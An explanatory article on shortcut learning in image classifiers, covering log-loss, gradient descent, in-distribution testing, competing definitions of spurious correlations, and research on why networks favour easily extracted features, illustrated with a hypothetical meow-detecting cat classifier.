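# Shortcut learning in image classifiers

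## How an image classifier is trained and tested

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" and "not a cat". The designers of a modern classifier collect pictures whose correct categories they already know, instead of writing down a rule that separates the categories. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match the correct ones. The program can reach that match by relying on something that usually accompanies the right answer but has little to do with what makes it right, which researchers call shortcut learning.

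Suppose engineers build a machine with a loudspeaker and a microphone to tell cats from other animals. It startles each animal with a noise, records the response and labels the animal a cat if the recording contains a meow. The machine would score well because most cats meow and few other animals make a similar sound, but it would misclassify every mute cat.

This thought experiment uses hypothetical numbers. In a group of 10,000 animals, half are cats. Two percent of the cats (100) are mute, and the rest meow when startled. Of the 5,000 animals that are not cats, one percent (50) make a sound that passes for a meow.

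| | Meow or something like it | No meow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 4,900 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Other animals | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| Total | 4,950 | 5,050 | 10,000 |

The 100 mute cats and the 50 impostors are the exceptions, meaning the animals for which the meow points to the wrong answer.

A classifier for still images receives only pixels, so the shortcut it learns may be a background or a mark in the picture. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail on cows elsewhere, and a pneumonia detector that could tell hospitals apart by features such as a metal token on the X-ray. *UNBOX* (2026), which presents a method for describing a classifier's categories in words using only its output probabilities, reports a "space bar" category that responds to scenes of typing whether or not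 the key is in view. Researchers can also add a shortcut deliberately. For *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), they added a square to the top left corner of fox pictures and the top right corner of cat pictures, so that the square's position was enough to identify the animal.

### From a picture to a probability

The input is everything the model receives about one example. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, is 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The label is the correct answer for the example, which in a cat classifier could be 1 for a cat and 0 for any other animal. A feature is any property of the input that the model can compute and use, such as the texture of the fur, the outline of the ears, a patch of green along the bottom edge or, if the input includes sound, a meow.

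A decision rule assigns an output to every possible input. "Cat if there is a meow" is one decision rule, and "cat if the body is built like a cat's" is another. On the 10,000 animals, the two rules give different answers only for the exceptions.

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple arithmetic. The earlier layers compute features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a number, its weight, and adds up the results together with a constant (the bias) to get a score $z$. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, gives the usual formula for turning that score into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the label is 1:

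$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88 and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. To get a yes-or-no answer, the designers pick a cut-off, normally 0.5, and label any image with a higher probability "cat". With more than two categories, the last layer produces one score for each, and a related formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

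The weights and biases in all the layers are the model's parameters. Training means finding good values for them, and large models have billions.

### Log-loss

To improve the parameters, the training procedure needs a single number that measures how bad the current ones are. *Machine Learning* (Cho, 2025) explains why the share of wrong answers does not work for this purpose. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a tiny change to a parameter almost never changes the share, which therefore doesn't show which way to move the parameter. Two models that misclassify a picture of a cat also count as equally wrong, even if one gave "cat" a probability of 0.10 and the other gave it 0.45, which is much closer to being right.

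Log-loss, which papers also call cross-entropy, solves the problem by scoring the probability itself. For one example with label $y$ and predicted probability $p$ it is

$$\text{loss} = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Only one of the two terms applies to each image. The loss is $-\log p$ for a cat and $-\log(1-p)$ for any other animal. With natural logarithms, a cat that receives a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a cat at 0.5 gives 0.69 and a cat at 0.02 gives 3.9. The loss is large for confident mistakes and grows without limit as the probability of the true label approaches zero. It also falls smoothly as the prediction improves, whereas accuracy changes only when the prediction crosses the cut-off. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) makes the same contrast.

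Log-loss has another property that matters for the meow. Suppose a model cannot distinguish the members of some group of animals, so that it must give them all the same probability $p$, and suppose a share $q$ of the group are cats. The average loss over the group is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

If the true probability of a class is $q$ and the model predicts $p$, the slope of the expected log-loss with respect to $p$ is $-q/p+(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero exactly when $p=q$. Berzal uses this derivation to show that the expected loss has its only minimum at the true probability. A model that minimises log-loss therefore predicts the actual frequency, as far as its features allow.

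If a model's only feature is whether an animal meows, the best probability it can give each group is the fraction of that group that are cats. Of the 4,950 animals that meow, 4,900 are cats, so the best probability is about 0.99. Of the 5,050 that do not, 100 are cats, so the best probability is about 0.02. The model therefore gives each mute cat a 2 percent chance of being a cat, which is a sound estimate from that feature alone.

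### Gradient descent and standard training

Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For every parameter it computes the slope of the loss, that is, how much the loss would rise if the parameter went up a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. The procedure then moves each parameter a small step in the downhill direction and starts again:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, g_t$$

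Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient and $\alpha$ for the step size. In a network with many layers, the backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient from the last layer back to the first.

One training example changes a weight in the last layer in proportion to $(y-p)\,x$, where $y$ is the label, $p$ is the model's prediction, and $x$ is the value of the feature. An example that the model already gets right with high confidence therefore barely changes the weight.

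In the meow model, let $x$ be 1 if the animal meows and 0 if it does not. The weight and the bias start at zero, so every animal gets a probability of 0.5. Each of the 4,900 meowing cats contributes 0.5 to the weight's update, and each of the 50 impostors contributes −0.5. Silent animals, including mute cats, contribute nothing because their $x$ is 0. The average contribution is (2,450 − 25) / 10,000, or about 0.24, so with a step size of 1 the weight rises to about 0.24 and the probability for a meowing animal rises from 0.5 to 0.56. On the following steps the bias begins to fall, which lowers the probability for silent animals. If the steps continue, the weight settles near 8.5 and the bias near −3.9, which give the probabilities of 0.99 and 0.02 calculated above.

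Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too long for large collections, so the procedure draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients and takes a step based on that estimate. The random sampling is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. A random batch of 100 animals contains one mute cat on average, and more than a third of batches contain none.

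Designers would ideally minimise the average loss over every example the model will ever meet. They do not have those examples, so they minimise the average over the ones they do have. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) sets out this substitution, which gives the approach its technical name, empirical risk minimisation or ERM. "Standard training" is a plainer term for it:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}_i(\theta)$$

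Each of the $n$ training examples has the same weight in this average. The formula contains only the labels and the model's probabilities, so the designers' idea of what makes an animal a cat enters it only through the examples they chose and the labels they gave them.

### Learning by reward

Standard training needs a correct answer for every output it adjusts, but when a system must act before it answers, nobody may know which action is best. Reinforcement learning, or reward learning, avoids this problem. The system acts, gives an answer and receives a reward, say 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It makes many attempts with some randomness in its choices, and the training procedure raises the probability of the choices that came before a reward. The machine with the loudspeaker could learn this way whether to startle the animal, without any label marking startling as the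 right action.

Some image classifiers are trained partly by reward. *EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) introduces one that views a picture through a short series of glimpses, as a human eye does. The component that chooses where to look next learns from a reward of 1 for a correct final label and 0 otherwise. The component that names the category is trained with ordinary log-loss.

With a reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward on an example equals the probability that the system gives the right answer. Reward learning maximises the average of that probability, while standard training maximises the average of its logarithm, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Taking the logarithm divides each example's gradient by the probability of a right answer. For a mute cat that the system labels correctly 2 percent of the time, this multiplies the gradient by 50, so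 under plain reward learning such a cat affects the parameters far less relative to the easy cases. Reward learning also makes the system's stated probabilities less accurate. *SanSi* (2026) notes that a reward of this kind is largest when the model puts all its probability on one option. For animals that meow, standard training leads to a probability of 0.99 for "cat", while the reward is highest if the system answers "cat" every time.

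### The in-distribution test and distribution shift

A model with a low loss on its training data may still misclassify new pictures, because a large enough model can memorise each training picture by details peculiar to it, such as a scratch on the lens or one particular sofa. Designers therefore usually split the available data at random into a training set and a test set, as Geirhos and colleagues describe. They fit the model's parameters using only the training set, then measure its accuracy on the test set.

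Because the split is random, the training and test sets come from the same source in the same way. Testing on such a set is called an in-distribution test, or in many papers an "i.i.d. test", for independent and identically distributed. The main result is normally the average accuracy, the share of all test examples that the model labels correctly. Accuracy ignores the model's confidence, so a correct "cat" label with a score of 0.51 counts as much as one with a score of 0.99.

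An in-distribution test is good at detecting memorisation, because a model that has only stored its training pictures will do badly on new ones. It is much worse at distinguishing between two decision rules that both work on the population in question. If the engineers draw another 10,000 animals in the same way as the first, they will again find roughly 100 mute cats and 50 other animals that meow, so a meow will be about as reliable a sign of a cat as before.

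Once in use outside the laboratory, a classifier may face distribution shift, meaning that features and labels occur together more or less often than they did in training. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes this formally by drawing the training examples from one distribution over inputs and labels, $p_S(x,y)$, and the later examples from a different one, $p_T(x,y)$. Learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the two distributions are related. For example, if the labels "cat" and "not a cat" were swapped while the animals stayed the same, no amount of earlier data would have prepared a model for the change.

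The shifts that matter for the meow rule are milder, since the meaning of "cat" stays fixed. Suppose a veterinary clinic that treats throat diseases buys the machine, and half of the cats it admits cannot meow. A rule based on anatomy would work as well as before, because these cats have the same bodies as other cats. The meow rule would miss half of the clinic's cats, even though its parameters have not changed since it did well on the test.

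## What makes a feature a shortcut

A shortcut is a decision rule, like the meow rule, that relies on a spurious correlation. It does well on data like the training data and fails when that correlation no longer holds. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between the label and a feature that is not relevant to the task as intended. This definition depends heavily on what "relevant" and "intended" mean, and researchers disagree about whether a definition can avoid those words.

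### Rules that pass the same test

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four sets, each contained in the one before it:

1. All possible decision rules, including useless ones.
2. Rules that label the training data correctly, including those that only memorise it.
3. Rules that also pass an in-distribution test.
4. The intended rule, which keeps working on data that differ systematically from the training data.

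A shortcut passes the in-distribution test but fails on data of a different kind.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, while moons are smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. The rule "star if there is a white pixel" is useless because every picture contains white pixels. But the network could classify the training pictures correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels or by location. Testing it on new pictures made in the same way can't show which of these rules it uses, because size and location still go with the category.

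Test pictures made differently from the training pictures can show which rule a network has learned. If the objects vary randomly in size and can appear in any corner, neither pixel count nor location identifies them. Geirhos and colleagues found that a simple three-layer network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing once location carried no information. They treat shape as the intended feature because people would go by shape, but add that the network could not have inferred this from the training pictures. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, cannot use location in this way.

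The meow rule mislabels 150 of the 10,000 animals, so on a strict reading of the scheme it is not one of the rules that fit the training data. Many real shortcuts have similar exceptions, and the scheme covers them only if "correctly" means "correctly in nearly all cases".

Psychologists have seen the same problem in animals. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A panel of 13 experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then compared questioners who knew the answer with questioners who did not, as he reported in his book *Clever Hans*. According to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, Hans was right 89 percent of the time when his owner knew the answer and the horse could see him, and 6 percent when the owner did not know it. Beran (2012), in *Did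 You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, explains that Hans used the questioners' tension, relaxation and changes of posture. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* also mentions head jerks and cues from the audience. More shows with questioners who knew the answers would not have revealed his reliance on these cues, because they would have been further in-distribution tests.

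Geirhos and colleagues also tell of rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story comes from a personal communication in the early 1990s, which the source confirmed by email in 2019, so it is more an illustration than a documented experiment. The rats did what earned the reward, and smell counts as a shortcut only because the experimenters wanted to study vision.

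### Relevance, stability and cause

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) builds the designers' wishes into its formal definition. A task maps a set of input features, $F_{\text{input}}$, to a set of target features, $F_{\text{target}}$, such as the label. Some of the input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and they form the set $F_{\text{relevant}}$. A correlation between an input feature $f_i$ and a target feature $f_j$ is spurious if

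$$f_i \in F_{\text{input}},\quad f_i \notin F_{\text{relevant}},\quad f_j \in F_{\text{target}}$$

A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The strength of a correlation doesn't determine whether it is spurious, so even a perfect one can be. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) instead describes a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. Taken literally, that would exclude location in the star-and-moon pictures, because location predicts the label perfectly there.

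Spurious correlations can come from the world or from the way people collect data. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, so the link between background and bird is world-induced. If a photographer's signature appeared only on the waterbird pictures in a dataset, the link between signature and bird would be sampling-induced. A larger, random sample of bird pictures would remove the signature's correlation but not the water's. The meow's correlation is world-induced too, since 98 percent of the cats in the example meow.

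The same correlation can be spurious for one task and useful for another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that if the designers wanted to sort birds by habitat, the background would become relevant and the bird's own features would become spurious.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a shortcut as a feature whose relationship with the label changes across a family of settings, such as different times or places. A stable feature has the same relationship with the label in all of them. In many image tasks, the stable feature $s(x)$ determines the label exactly, so that $y = d(s(x))$ for some function $d$. The shortcut then adds no information about the label beyond $s(x)$, but standard training can still produce a model that relies on it.

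*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a narrower definition that does not fit that last case well. It requires a spurious feature to carry information about the target during training that the core feature lacks, and to carry no such information once the model is in use. Shape alone determines the label in every star-and-moon picture, so location would not count as spurious, although the network relied on it and failed. The definition by stability handles this example better.

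In statistics, a spurious correlation is one between two things that have no causal link. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. The moon affects both, so they vary together, but changing the tide would not change the light. The correlation is still stable enough to predict the tide from the light. A feature can therefore be a reliable predictor even if it has no causal link to what it predicts.

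Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the causal idea into a requirement on the model. Let $Z$ be something that should not affect the prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had had the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. The model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

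Suppose a model that predicts star ratings from film reviews should not depend on a film's genre. It fails this requirement if changing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, to "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, changes the predicted rating. The link between genre and rating may come from a common cause, for instance if fans of romantic comedies rate all films more generously than horror fans do. It may also come from how the dataset was selected, for instance if it includes only films with at least 100 reviews and only excellent horror films get that many. Someone still has to decide which features should not affect the prediction, because whether a dependency is spurious is, according to Veitch and colleagues, "a problem-specific judgement".

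Most researchers do not use the causal definition. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 (4 percent) defined or discussed spuriousness in causal terms. The most common concern, in 44 percent, was whether a correlation holds on new data. Relevance to the task came up in 36 percent, harm in 28 percent, and whether a human would use the same correlation in 18 percent. A paper could fall into several of these categories.

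### Four cases

The definitions agree on easy cases and come apart on harder ones.

| Feature | Relevant to the task? | Stable across settings? | Causally linked to the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signature found only on waterbird pictures | No | No, another photographer's pictures break the link | No |
| Grass behind a cow | No, if the task is to recognise the animal | On one farm yes, on a beach no | Arguably, since cows go where they can graze |
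| Grey, wrinkled skin as a sign of an elephant | Partly, since the skin belongs to the animal | Usually, but not among hairless cats | Yes |
| A meow as a sign of a cat | No, if the task is to go by anatomy | Among healthy cats yes, at the throat clinic no | Yes |

Only the signature has the same answer in every column. Whether grass is a shortcut under the stability definition depends on the settings, which have to be specified first. A classifier used only on images of one farm's pastures can safely rely on grass, but its rule is still a shortcut under the relevance definition.

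In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) give the example of a hairless cat that a classifier may mistake for an elephant because of its skin. Skin is a good clue to what an animal is, but treating it as the whole definition is a mistake, a point Geirhos and colleagues make about texture in general. The fault therefore lies more in the decision rule than in the feature.

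Li, Gai and Zhang therefore define shortcut features by comparison. Suppose some pairs of pictures differ in skin but not shape, and others differ in shape but not skin. Skin is a shortcut relative to shape if the model is more likely to separate the pairs that differ in skin, after allowing for how often each kind of pair really has different labels. This definition fits the hairless cat well. However, they also prove that if some feature matches the labels exactly, any model with an accuracy above zero and below 100 percent has a shortcut relative to that feature. This includes models that err at random, so the definition is too broad to single out the meow machine's particular fault.

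The meow is the hardest of the four to classify under the causal definition. Being a cat causes the animal to meow, so the correlation is not spurious in the statistical sense. The meow is also not an artefact. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) uses that word for features that can help prediction but come partly from the way an instrument or a brain processes its input. A lens flare, for example, indicates where the light is, but its appearance depends on both the lens and the light. Buckner used to get a migraine aura, a jagged pattern across the field of vision, while cycling through a certain German forest on sunny days. The aura was a perfect sign of the forest but was not part of it. A meow, by contrast, comes from the cat, even though the machine's noise prompts it.

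Under a stricter causal test, a feature passes only if changing it would change the correct label. This test excludes the meow, which the looser causal test allows, but it also excludes much of what designers want a classifier to use. Silencing a cat does not turn it into another animal, and neither does shaving it, so both the meow and fur fail. Whiskers, ears and most other single traits fail for the same reason.

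Whether looks are a better basis for classification than the meow depends on where the labels come from. If people label photographs by looking at them, what the photograph shows determines the label. Puli and colleagues have tasks of this kind in mind when they say that a bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird. If the labels come from a genetic test, looks are effects of being a cat, just as the meow is. Looks still have a practical advantage because they include many features. A mutation that removes the fur leaves the skull, ears and gait as they were, whereas a single throat disease can remove the meow, which is all the meow rule uses. But a classifier that relies on looks would still label a realistic enough toy as a cat.

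### Does spuriousness depend on what people want?

If every definition needs somebody to choose a task, a variable or a list of settings, perhaps no correlation is spurious in itself. The argument for this view runs as follows:

1. The training data and the loss do not record which features the designers had in mind.
2. Several decision rules can fit the training data and pass an in-distribution test.
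3. These rules give different answers on other data, and no rule is right under every conceivable distribution shift.
4. To call one of them a shortcut, somebody must therefore choose the task or the shifts that count.
5. That choice depends on what people want from the classifier.
6. So no correlation is spurious apart from a human intention.

The star-and-moon pictures show that several rules can fit the same data. Buckner compares this problem to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman defined "grue" as green before some time $t$ or blue after it, so every emerald seen before $t$ supports "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green". He concluded that people prefer "green" only because the word is entrenched in their practices. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive, a history that neural networks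 do not share.

Bell and Wang argue that every correlation fails under some possible distribution, so if a correlation had to hold under all of them, every correlation would be spurious. Researchers must therefore choose the distributions they care about, though Bell and Wang found that few papers say which. They conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder", a phrase that Geirhos and colleagues also use for the intended solution.

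Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) provide experimental support in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They started from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. For each picture, they picked a target category at random, changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned the picture to that category, and then relabelled the picture with it. To a person, the new dataset looks badly mislabelled, since a picture of a dog may carry the label "cat". Yet a new classifier trained on it labelled 63.3 percent of the unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for training on the original pictures.

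In a harder version, all pictures of one category received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently indicated the wrong answer. The classifier still reached 43.7 percent accuracy on the ordinary test. Ordinary photographs evidently contain patterns that people cannot see but that help identify what is in them. Ilyas and colleagues call these features non-robust, because tiny changes to the pixels can reverse what the features indicate. They write that, to a classifier, "a tail" or "ears" is no more natural than any other equally predictive feature.

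Patterns that work on new photographs are hard to dismiss just because people cannot see them. Bell and Wang point out that in medicine, designers may want a system to do better than people, in which case requiring human-like features could hinder it.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for a test that does not rely on human perception. They made datasets that kept only the robust or only the non-robust features, and trained models on them in four ways, one with labels and three without, for example by filling in hidden patches. They scored each model by the accuracy of a simple classifier built on what it had learned, as a share of the accuracy with the full pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, non-robust features scored 0.645 with ordinary labeled training but only 0.074 with contrastive learning, which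 trains a model to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. Robust features scored 0.880 and 0.775 respectively.

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training. Their test is close to Buckner's earlier proposal to try many different methods on the same data and trust a feature more if it keeps turning up. But the researchers extracted the features from models trained with labels, which may have biased the test towards that kind of training. A feature that only one method can use may also still be a real property of the picture. Buckner's example is the plumage of certain birds, which looks dull to people but vivid to birds with an extra type of colour receptor.

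The best reply to the argument from intention is that once the settings are chosen, a rule's accuracy in each can be measured and doesn't depend on what the designers wanted. The meow rule labels 98.5 percent of the original animals correctly and misses half of the cats at the throat clinic. This would be true even if the designers had wanted the machine to listen for meows. Veitch and colleagues prove a more general result that also doesn't depend on anyone's wishes once $Z$ and the settings are fixed. They compare settings that have the same causal relationships and label frequencies, and differ only in the common causes or selection effects that link $Z$ with the label. If the label causes the features, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the text of the review, then among counterfactually invariant models, the one with the lowest expected loss in training also has the lowest expected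 loss in the new setting.

The reply shows that the argument's conclusion is easy to overstate, but not that a correlation can be spurious by itself. People choose the task and where to use the classifier, but whether a rule fails there is a matter of fact, and designers can be badly wrong about it. They may also not control where others use their system, since a clinic can buy the meow machine without asking what its makers designed it for.

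The remaining disagreement is about rules that never fail in use. Suppose the farm classifier identifies cows by the grass and is only ever shown cows on the farm. Under the stability definition, nothing is wrong with it, but under the relevance definition, it gets the right answers for the wrong reason. More data from the farm would not settle which description is better, because that depends on whether the designers care only about the answers or also about how the classifier reaches them.

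### Overfitting, wrong labels and the wrong task

Overfitting is a different fault from shortcut learning. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, and this shows up in an in-distribution test. A model can have both faults if it uses a shortcut for most examples and memorises the exceptions.

Errors in the labels can hide a shortcut completely. Suppose a clerk labels the 10,000 animals by listening to the recordings, and so writes "not a cat" for the 100 mute cats and "cat" for the 50 impostors. The meow rule now scores 100 percent, while a perfect anatomical rule scores 98.5 percent. A test set labelled by the same clerk would be misleading in the same way. Correcting the labels makes the 150 exceptions count against the meow rule again.

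When a task is wrongly specified, the labels are accurate but measure something other than what the designers need. Veitch and colleagues describe a system meant to rate the quality of product reviews and trained on the number of "helpful" votes each review received. If readers simply prefer cheerful reviews, a model that relies on cheerfulness predicts the votes correctly. More reviews with accurate vote counts would only reinforce that rule, whereas more mute cats with accurate labels would count against the meow rule. To fix the review system, the designers would have to replace the votes with a better measure of quality.

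## Why models prefer features that are easy to extract

A network does not always learn the most reliable decision rule that fits its training data. It may rely on a feature that predicts the correct label 85 percent of the time even when another feature in the same input does so 90 percent of the time.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains such choices by two properties of a feature: predictivity, or how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability, or how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. Predictivity can be calculated by counting in the data alone, but availability also depends on the model. In the star-and-moon example, location was easy for the three-layer network to extract, but a convolutional network could not use it.

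Suppose the engineers add a camera to the meow machine, so each input contains a recording and a photograph. The meow has a predictivity of 98.5 percent, and the animal's appearance might reach 99.5 percent. But the meow is much easier to extract, because it is a loud sound in an otherwise silent recording, while the cat's appearance is spread over thousands of pixels that change with pose, light and distance. A classifier that weighed the two by predictivity alone would rely mainly on the photograph.

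### Two features with known properties

Nobody knows exactly how predictive or available a feature of a real photograph is, so Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set both. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on $\mu$ if the label is +1 and on $-\mu$ if it is −1. The sign of the number is therefore a guess at the label, and the predictivity $\rho$ is how often that guess is right:

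$$\rho_i = \Pr\left(y = \text{sign}(z_i)\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{erf}\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right)$$

Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under a bell curve. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a $\mu$ of about 1.28, and 0.85 requires about 1.04.

The network does not receive the two hidden numbers. It receives 100 numbers that contain both features, added together:

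$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Each $w$ is a random direction in the 100-dimensional input, and $\alpha$ is the amplification. Raising $\alpha$ makes the feature account for more of the variation in the input, as repeating the same information in many pixels would. It doesn't change the sign of $z$, so the feature's predictivity stays the same.

The other way to change availability is nesting, which means passing a feature through one or more layers of a random network before adding it to the input. The feature's information is still there, but a model has to undo the scrambling to use it.

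Some reliance on the shortcut is correct, because two imperfect clues together are better than one. In the main experiments, the two features had a correlation of 0.6 among examples with the same label. With predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, the best possible classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. It is right 90.7 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the core feature alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore count only the excess:

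$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

One way to measure a classifier's reliance on a shortcut is to test it on 900 inputs, which pair each of 30 values of the shortcut feature with each of 30 values of the core feature, and compare how closely its answers follow the sign of each feature. A classifier that follows only the shortcut scores +1, one that follows only the core feature scores −1, and one that follows both equally scores 0.

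### What increases the bias

Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 examples with the core feature's predictivity fixed at 0.9. When the shortcut was equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever feature had more amplification. They also relied more on a less predictive shortcut when its amplification was high enough, for example when its predictivity was 0.85 and its amplification was 64 times the core feature's.

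On the same dataset, the bias grew as the researchers added layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) may help explain why. It reports that networks encode the spurious feature mostly in the early layers and forget the core feature mostly in the later ones, so a deeper network may have more chances to lose it.

Nonlinearity matters even more. A network normally applies an activation function between its layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without such a function, any stack of layers is equivalent to a single weighted sum. Linear networks showed almost no shortcut bias, while one hidden layer with ReLU was enough to produce it. This is partly because a linear model can cancel amplification exactly. If a feature becomes 64 times larger, dividing its weight by 64 leaves the predictions unchanged.

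As expected, the networks also favoured the shortcut when both features had the same amplification but the core feature was nested behind more scrambling layers.

The researchers then turned the two hidden numbers into pictures. The shortcut set the colour of a circle, and the core feature set the colour of a square. They trained ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer convolutional network, and varied the size of the circle. When the two features were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large on their scale, the network favoured it even if it was less predictive than the square. This is strong evidence that availability affects which feature the network uses, because a small patch is enough to show the circle's colour, so the extra pixels add no information about the label.

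Background in a photograph usually covers more pixels than the object. Hermann and colleagues tested whether this affects which of the two a network relies on, using Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the "wrong" scene fell much faster than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey made the network rely more on the bird.

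In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) compared different types of model on the same data. They added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to pictures from four standard collections, in a different position for each category, and measured how much accuracy fell on pictures without the square. Vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compare all the patches with one another, lost the most accuracy, followed by networks that connect every pixel to every unit in the next layer, and then convolutional networks. The square was equally predictive for all three, so predictivity cannot explain the difference. Larger training steps also increased reliance on the square.

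### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why ReLU networks have this bias and linear ones do not. Their argument uses the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for very wide networks. In this approximation, a trained network predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs, as computed by the kernel. The prediction is a weighted sum of the kernel's basic patterns, called eigenfunctions.

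For the two-feature data, only one pattern in a linear network's kernel matters. Slightly amplifying a feature changes how much of that pattern the prediction contains, which multiplies every score by the same number and leaves every decision unchanged. A ReLU network's approximate kernel has two patterns that matter, and amplifying a feature changes their proportions in the prediction, which can change the decisions.

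Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the amplifications of the two features, and let $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ measure how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in each. In a linear network the two sensitivities are always equal in size. In a ReLU network the difference is

$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| = C\left(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2\right)$$

where $C$ is positive. The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and $\mu$, and a less predictive feature can make up for its errors by being more available. With predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, the formula puts the tipping point at an amplification ratio of 1.28 / 1.04, or about 1.24.

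The proof assumes a very wide network with one hidden layer and replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic formula. It also assumes that examples with the same label hardly differ, which fits poorly with features that are wrong 10 or 15 percent of the time. The difference between the sensitivities appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity that Hermann and colleagues study. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, and it does not cover the effect of depth.

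### Simplicity bias

An older explanation is that training favours simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the task of telling white swans from bears. Colour is a simple rule that fails only for polar bears, while shape is a more complicated rule that works for nearly all bears.

Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature. A linear feature needs only one piece, for example when positive values belong to one category and negative values to the other. In a "slab" feature, the categories alternate in bands along the number line, so five bands require four pieces.

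Researchers trained networks on data with one linear feature and many slab features, each of which was enough to identify the label. To see which features a network used, they replaced a feature's values with values from random other examples. Scrambling the linear feature this way reduced the network to guessing, while scrambling all the slab features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The same networks learned the slab features well when the researchers removed the linear feature.

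In a harder test, the linear feature predicted the correct label only 95 percent of the time, while every seven-band slab predicted it 100 percent of the time. The networks still relied on the linear feature and reached about 95 percent accuracy on new data. A shortcut can therefore lower accuracy even on in-distribution data.

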